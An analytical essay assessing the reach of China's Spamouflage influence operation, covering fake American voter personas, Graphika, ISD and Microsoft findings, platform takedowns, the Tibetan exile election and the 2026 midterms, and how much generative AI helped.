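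The account WubbaLubbaDub18 posted standard Spamouflage material from 2020 until it went silent in April 2022, then returned in May 2023, writing in English. At first it posted AI-generated "movie posters" and anti-Biden texts, and nobody responded. In mid-May its operator started engaging with genuine Trump supporters. By the end of the month its posts were getting dozens of reactions, and most continued to get dozens or hundreds until at least February 2024. The operator was already using AI images before the account had an audience, so the conversations with Trump supporters explain the growth better than the technology does.

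WubbaLubbaDub18 also presented pro-China messages from an American perspective. In September 2023, Spamouflage's ordinary accounts celebrated a new Huawei phone as a victory over US sanctions and were largely ignored. The account presented the same phone as a failure of the Biden administration, and two of its posts received between 16,000 and 20,000 views each.

The most successful account was ktwsports, which posed as a 43-year-old man in Los Angeles. Its photographs came from a Danish travel blogger. Thomas thought a person was writing its posts because they had occasional spelling and grammar mistakes. In February 2024 the account shared a clip from the Russian state broadcaster RT claiming that Biden and the CIA had sent a neo-Nazi to fight in Ukraine. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones reposted it with his own comment.

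| Post | Views | Likes | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ktwsports, original post | more than 416,100 | 921 | 567 |
| Alex Jones, repost | 365,500 | 7,100 | more than 3,200 |

Jones probably brought in much of the original post's audience, in which case this measures his reach as much as the fake account's.

Graphika saw similarities between the accounts ISD had identified and its own set but treated the two groups as "adjacent but separate clusters". ISD's accounts targeted Trump's supporters, while Graphika's addressed a broader public and appealed to patriotism more than to any politician. Graphika's accounts also criticised Trump at times, and only one explicitly adopted a MAGA identity. Graphika saw its own set as more typical of Spamouflage's general effort to deepen American divisions and make the country look weak.

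These differences in audience and content do not establish that different people ran the two groups. Harlan Report, which steadily supported Trump, would fit ISD's description quite well.

Microsoft grouped the activity differently, tracking a second Chinese-linked group, Storm-1852, separately from Spamouflage. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) describes how Storm-1852 had turned to short videos mocking Biden, some with hundreds of thousands of views. A month later, Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) added that most of the group's personas posed as conservative voters, that the personas used follow trains, and that some had disappeared from social media after reports about them.

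Microsoft did not name Harlan Report, but the account closely resembles Storm-1852's personas. If Harlan was one of them, Graphika and Microsoft attributed the most successful account in *The #Americans* to different operations. Neither company has publicly settled the question. Microsoft also found that in April and May 2024 hundreds of Spamouflage accounts stoked anger over pro-Palestinian protests at US universities, and that some of them posed as student protesters.

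Other accounts posing as Americans may well have gone undetected. Thomas (2024), in *How a Chinese Influence Operation Is Targeting Pro-Trump Communities Online*, explained that she could link the accounts she examined to Spamouflage only because the operators had reused old accounts without deleting their history. Harlan Report and Common fireman also had revealing histories. Outsiders would find it much harder to catch an operator who started with a clean account, though a platform might still do so with data such as IP addresses. The known accounts are therefore probably the ones whose operators were careless, and their number is a poor guide to the total.

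### How the platforms and China responded

Within days of Thomas's April report, X suspended the three accounts she had named by handle, without making clear why. In September, X suspended several of the accounts linked to Spamouflage after questions about their authenticity, but did not say whether Graphika's report had prompted the suspensions, according to the Associated Press' *China-linked ‘Spamouflage’ network mimics Americans online to sway US political debate*. Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* noted that Harlan Report's X account was among those suspended.

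TikTok banned Harlan Report and the other TikTok accounts Graphika had identified, according to Michigan Public's *China is pushing divisive political messages online using fake U.S. voters* (2024). TikTok had taken down the popular Biden video the week before. YouTube told Bing and Paul that it had already found and closed the channel in its own investigations, and that the channel had very few views. Meta said it had removed Spamouflage activity in two places on its platforms, neither of which had gained much of a real audience.

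Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Associated Press that the findings were full of "prejudice and malicious speculation". The embassy had used almost the same words about the Wolf News report in 2023. Liu also said that China had no intention of interfering in the election, but he did not address the evidence about particular accounts.

### Congressional races

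Graphika predicted that Chinese operators would "almost certainly" keep trying to influence American political debate through the election. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024*, dated October 23, 2024, describes Spamouflage campaigns against four Republican members of Congress who had publicly denounced China's government. The campaigns began in July and picked up in September.

At least one account attacked Representative Barry Moore of Alabama for supporting Israel, often in antisemitic language. About two dozen accounts accused Senator Marco Rubio, who was not up for election that year, of corruption. In late September the operators began attacking Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and by early October they were promoting her Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson. In mid-October a handful of accounts accused Representative Michael McCaul of Texas, whom China had sanctioned after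 he visited Taiwan, of abusing his office for personal gain.

These campaigns do not fully fit Graphika's description of an operation that disparaged politicians of every kind. The operators had attacked both sides in the presidential race, but in these campaigns they targeted opponents of Beijing and, in Blackburn's case, openly backed a rival. That is compatible with the US intelligence assessment, which concerned the presidential race.

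The posts about Moore attracted some real users, though Microsoft gave no figures. The campaign against Blackburn received "virtually no authentic engagement", even though the operators tagged celebrities, politicians and news outlets. Microsoft did not report any use of AI in the four campaigns. Deccan Herald's *Chinese influence operation targets US down-ballot races, Microsoft says* (2024) reports that China's embassy again denied any interference and called the claims "full of malicious speculations".

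## What Stubbs said about reach, and what later evidence shows

Stubbs made much the same argument in several interviews when Graphika published *The #Americans* in September 2024. He told Klepper, of the Associated Press, that Spamouflage had "become more aggressive in its efforts to infiltrate and to sway" American political conversations. He told Bing and Paul, of Reuters, that this was the report's key takeaway. He said the operators were using more advanced deception and exploiting arguments that Americans were already having with one another. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, he said the operators wanted to portray the United States as a declining power with weak leaders and a failing system of government.

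In Scripps News' *How China is using 'spamouflage' to influence US voters* (2024), Stubbs described Spamouflage's aim as changing how people talk about American politics in general. He didn't think it was trying to decide the election.

Graphika supported the claim that the operators had become "more aggressive" by pointing to their shift to attacking candidates and creating fake voter personas. This evidence describes the operators' behavior and doesn't show whether anyone watched or believed their posts.

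When NPR asked about Spamouflage's success, Stubbs called it a "high volume, low impact" operation. He said its operators post a great deal and some of it occasionally catches on, but he doubted that this would work in the long term. He also cautioned that the accounts in the report were "one small sliver" of the operation, large parts of which dealt with Hong Kong and the Indo-Pacific and had little to do with the election.

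Stubbs told CyberScoop that the results were weak because the operators faced a language barrier and had learned their trade on China's closed internet, where people argue and share things very differently. That is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because the pro-Trump accounts that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found had built a real American following.

Stubbs sounded more alarmed on a podcast from the Pell Center at Salve Regina University, where, according to Graphika's *Spamouflage* (2024), he said that "this is a big and credible threat". That is hard to reconcile with "low impact" unless he meant the size of the operation and the persistence of its operators. He probably did, since he also said that public discussion should stick to what researchers had observed.

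The episode description for The Active Measures Newsletter Podcast's *Spamouflage with Jack Stubbs* mentions a fine line between informing the public and needlessly doing the propagandists' work. Graphika (2024) listed the Associated Press, Reuters, The Wall Street Journal and Politico among the outlets that covered its report. These outlets almost certainly reached more people than the 15 X accounts did, though their readers at least learned that the accounts were fake.

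### The video with 1.5 million views

The main exception was a TikTok video that Harlan Report, the fake conservative news outlet, posted in July 2024. It showed Biden stumbling over his words at a press conference during NATO's 75th anniversary summit. The caption misquoted him so that he seemed to make a sexual reference. Bing and Paul noted that similar posts were circulating widely at the time.

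AI probably had no part in the video. Like the outlet's other videos, it used real news footage, and the deception was in the caption, which anyone could have written. Graphika linked the persona to AI only through its former profile picture on X. An operator may have asked a chatbot for help with the caption, but the video's success can be explained without that.

The view count was 5,000 times the 300-view ceiling of the Wolf News videos. If most of the views were real, TikTok had shown the video to people far outside the operation's own accounts. But the count doesn't show how many people watched, whether they could vote in the United States, or whether they believed the caption. Similar clips were already popular, so many viewers might have seen the same misquotation from an American account even without this video.

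Some views may also have been fake. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre that tests how platforms handle paid manipulation, found in 2024 that the platforms' efforts against fake likes and views were largely ineffective. In a later test, it found that TikTok resisted fake comments on advertisements better than Instagram did, but that is weak evidence about views of ordinary videos. Nobody has reported that Harlan Report's views were bought, and Graphika treated the video as a rare case of real traction.

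Stubbs compared the operators' method to throwing spaghetti at a wall. The comparison fits most of Spamouflage well but doesn't quite fit Harlan Report. Within about four months of the TikTok account's first video, several of its other videos had hundreds of thousands of views. One showed CNN panellists discussing the network's interview with Kamala Harris. CyberScoop reported that more than one of the outlet's videos on X and TikTok had passed a million views, although Graphika's report documents only one.

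One account's run of hits seems due more to its format than to luck. It posted short clips of real footage with a partisan joke that many people already enjoyed. The platform mattered too, since the persona's YouTube channel had very few views when YouTube closed it. Because TikTok banned the account, we don't know how long the run would have lasted. If Harlan Report belonged to the other Chinese group that Microsoft was tracking, Spamouflage's own record in 2024 was even weaker than Graphika's report suggests.

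### *Cheap Tricks*

In *The #Americans*, Graphika judged it "very likely" that Chinese operators would keep experimenting with new methods. It expected them to use generative AI to expand their output, build better personas and co-opt real people such as influencers.

A year later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed nine influence operations for Graphika, most of them Russian or Chinese. They found that AI had helped operators produce more content more quickly, but that the content was still poor, with broken text, stiff presenters and profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark. Judging by public engagement figures, few real users were interested. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that researchers' earlier fears of more sophisticated and convincing operations had been "largely overstated". Graphika's 2023 forecast had been right about speed and scale but,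 on this evidence, wrong about quality.

A network that Graphika called Falsos Amigos is typical. Its operators, very likely in China, ran 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that published AI-written summaries and translations of articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The operators tried to hide where the articles came from but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

*Cheap Tricks* contains little new information about Spamouflage. Its examples are the synthetic faces of 2020, the Wolf News anchors and Harlan's former profile picture, and it has no new figures on their audience. It shows that Spamouflage used AI in similar ways to other operations, but it isn't a second test of Spamouflage's reach.

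Sadek and Fulde-Hardy called their sample "representative" without explaining how they chose it. They could only include operations that somebody had already caught, so the sample probably overrepresents careless operators, as Graphika's set of American personas did.

Graphika also sells this kind of intelligence. It publishes some cases and provides other reporting to subscribers, so its public reports are not a random sample. Stubbs said on the podcast that the company had a duty to inform the public as well as serve its clients. Such a company would normally gain from making the threat look large, which makes its repeated findings of low reach somewhat easier to believe but doesn't fix the sampling problem.

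There is also evidence that AI can increase output without making propaganda less convincing. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after its operators adopted AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* (2025), the site was DCWeekly.org and the researchers examined nearly 23,000 of its articles. Output doubled and the articles remained as persuasive as before. This counts against the idea that AI propaganda has to be crude. However, persuasive articles still need readers, and reach was the weak point in most of Graphika's cases.

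### Shadow Play

Of Graphika's own examples, Shadow Play is the hardest to reconcile with its conclusion. The network of at least 30 YouTube channels promoted China and disparaged the United States, mostly in video essays with AI-generated voices. When the Australian think tank ASPI exposed it in *Shadow Play* (2023) that December, the channels had published more than 4,500 videos and had just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. The videos averaged roughly 27,000 views each. ASPI called the network one of the most successful China-related influence operations ever seen on social media.

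Sadek and Fulde-Hardy repeated these totals but wrote that the videos had failed to attract organic engagement. Some videos had no comments, and inauthentic accounts had probably written the comments on the others. ASPI's analysts had also read the comments but saw signs of a genuine audience.

The two teams may have looked at different material. YouTube took down 19 of the channels within about a day of hearing from ASPI, and Graphika's report shows more recent videos. People also often watch videos without commenting, so an empty comment section is weak evidence that nobody watched. ASPI said that only YouTube could establish whether the views were real, manipulated or a mixture, and YouTube does not seem to have published an answer.

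Even if nine in ten views were fake, 12 million would remain, eight times the count for Harlan Report's most-viewed video. There are other signs of real interest. One channel took money from American and Canadian companies to support its videos, and a claim that Iran had switched to China's BeiDou satellite navigation system began to spread on X and other platforms within hours of appearing on the channels.

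Shadow Play is a good reason to doubt that AI-made propaganda always fails to find viewers. It is much weaker evidence against what Stubbs said about Spamouflage, because ASPI could not match the network to any known state operation. ASPI suspected a commercial operator working with some degree of state direction, funding or encouragement.

### The Tibetan exile election

The clearest later example of AI helping Spamouflage comes from the February 2026 vote among Tibetans in exile, a very small electorate. They elect a leader and parliament for the Central Tibetan Administration, their government in Dharamshala, India, which China does not recognise. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026) describes how Spamouflage accounts on Tumblr attacked candidates before the vote. The accounts published AI-generated articles simultaneously in English and Tibetan. On X, 103 coordinated accounts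 posted AI-generated cartoons of the candidates, with the candidates' names as hashtags.

Graphika judged that AI had "most likely" made it possible to produce so much in two languages, and called the translation fluent. This is a change from the Taiwan election, when the operators captioned their memes in the wrong kind of Chinese characters. Few people can write political articles in Tibetan, and even fewer would do so for Beijing, so AI probably saves the operators more effort in Tibetan than in English.

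Graphika's article includes no audience figures. The Atlantic Council's researchers looked at the same campaign on other platforms in DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026), published two days before the parliamentary vote on April 26. They found 90 Facebook profiles and 13 Instagram accounts. (These also add up to 103, but they are not the accounts that Graphika counted on X.)

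Some of the Facebook profiles had taken part in a similar campaign in July 2022, which allows a rough comparison of Spamouflage with and without AI images. The pictures had improved, but they did not attract a larger audience. Fake profiles shared one post more than 300 times, and no real users reacted to it. Virtually none of the posts attracted organic engagement, although one started an active discussion in a Tibetan group. DFRLab suggested that this might be because the operators used ordinary Facebook profiles, which had little reach of their own.

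Penpa Tsering, the exile government's leader and the campaign's most frequent target, won a second term in February. His win doesn't prove the campaign had no effect, because in such a small community one discussion among influential people could matter more than a large audience on TikTok.

Graphika's tone had also changed since *Cheap Tricks*, in which Sadek and Fulde-Hardy described AI content as crude and easy to spot. Four months later, the company wrote that interference narratives were "becoming increasingly difficult to discern from reality". The fluent Tibetan articles give that some support. But the company's article also covers unrelated campaigns in Bangladesh and Colombia and ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration, so the individual cases deserve more weight than the general warning.

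### The 2026 midterms

On October 30, 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, Graphika published a follow-up called *The #Americans - Season 2*. Graphika's analysts had found three sets of Spamouflage-linked activity on X that used much the same methods as in 2024.

| Activity | Followers of the main account | What Graphika found |
|---|---|---|
| SpeedySMM | 13,700 | Likely successor to a Spamouflage account that X had removed |
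| Josiah Taylor | 14,700 | Conservative persona promoted by four accounts with Spamouflage histories |
| Coolture | more than 200,000 | Philippine culture account, dormant from 2022 to 2024 and then repurposed |

The operators were still careless. All three sets contained the wide punctuation marks that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. Coolture posted both for and against Trump and also supported the American Communist Party, an odd mixture for a real voter. Graphika's key findings include only one use of AI, in a video criticising the democratic process.

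Coolture's following is the largest number in the report, and Graphika wrote that such an account gives Spamouflage a "built-in reach" that most of its personas lack. The analysts could not tell whether the operators had hijacked the account or bought it. Its followers had presumably signed up for posts about the Philippines, and many may be inactive or unable to vote in American elections. A follower count measures a possible audience, but most of the engagement across the three sets came from accounts inside each network.

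SpeedySMM was the exception, regularly drawing responses from real users as well as fake ones. Since June 2025 it had posted about American politics, including attacks on Democratic leaders during the government shutdown that October. Like Harlan Report, it did better than the other accounts, and Graphika did not attribute this to AI.

The follow-up partly supports the 2024 forecast. The operators had kept experimenting, and taking over an established account is close to co-opting a real influencer. There is little sign of the better personas Graphika also expected.

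### Harassment, conversation and private channels

Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub and has tracked Spamouflage, was blunter than Stubbs. In ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), he said there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation" and called the operation famously bad at imitating Americans. But he thought it was more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts often attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora as part of Beijing's effort to silence its critics.

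Reach is a poor measure of that. A hundred abusive replies may have only one real reader, the person they are meant to frighten, and they succeed if that person stops posting. ASPI made the same point in 2023, arguing that such campaigns seek to silence and psychologically harm their targets rather than win engagement. Linvill gave no figure for how many people had fallen silent, which would be hard to count. Still, his point was mostly missing from the debate over Stubbs's "low impact", which was mainly about whether Americans had noticed some fake voters.

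Linvill and his co-director, Patrick Warren, also question whether propaganda has to persuade anyone. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with them about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. The Russians invented stories about Volodymyr Zelensky buying luxury goods and used influencers to introduce the stories to communities inclined to believe them.

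The researchers chose 11 of these stories, many of which contained a word that people had hardly ever used alongside Zelensky's name, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". They measured what share of the X posts mentioning him also contained the word, before and after each story appeared. The share rose from near zero to an average of about 8% in the week after a story's release. A keyword count like this would normally include posts that mock or debunk a story, but Linvill argues that getting people to talk about it is already a success.

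This is close to the aim Stubbs attributed to Spamouflage, so low persuasion alone would not prove that the operation had failed. But the Russian result is hard to apply to Spamouflage, because Storm-1516 depended on influencers with real followers, whereas most Spamouflage posts circulate among the operation's own accounts and never reach a conversation they could change. Linvill's two views are therefore consistent. Harlan Report did reach people, but its effect would be hard to isolate with this method, because its most popular video repeated a joke others were already telling. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for Spamouflage.

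A different objection is that researchers may be looking in the wrong places. Cook (2026), in *How China Might Target US Midterms*, agreed that no research showed Chinese propaganda playing a pivotal role in the midterms, especially compared with Russia's efforts. But she saw "significant blind spots" in Chinese AI models and in WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with an estimated 1.5 million users in the United States. Much of what those users share goes through private group chats, which outside companies like Graphika can't easily monitor. The concern has some basis, as ASPI had found accounts linked to Spamouflage promoting the book about Tsai Ing-wen on WeChat in 2024.

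Cook's evidence shows that false stories circulate there, but not that Beijing planted them or that they changed votes. It comes largely from a University of Texas study based on interviews with 20 Chinese Americans. One said that months before the Boston mayoral election, her father came across a report that an Asian American woman had won. Younger relatives were often reluctant to correct their elders in a family chat, so such errors could go unchallenged.

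Cook pointed out that American developers increasingly build on Chinese systems such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which reflect the Chinese government's positions on its domestic politics and human rights. Researchers put 20 polling-style questions about the midterms to five American and two Chinese models, and the Chinese models' answers did not differ sharply from those of the American models.
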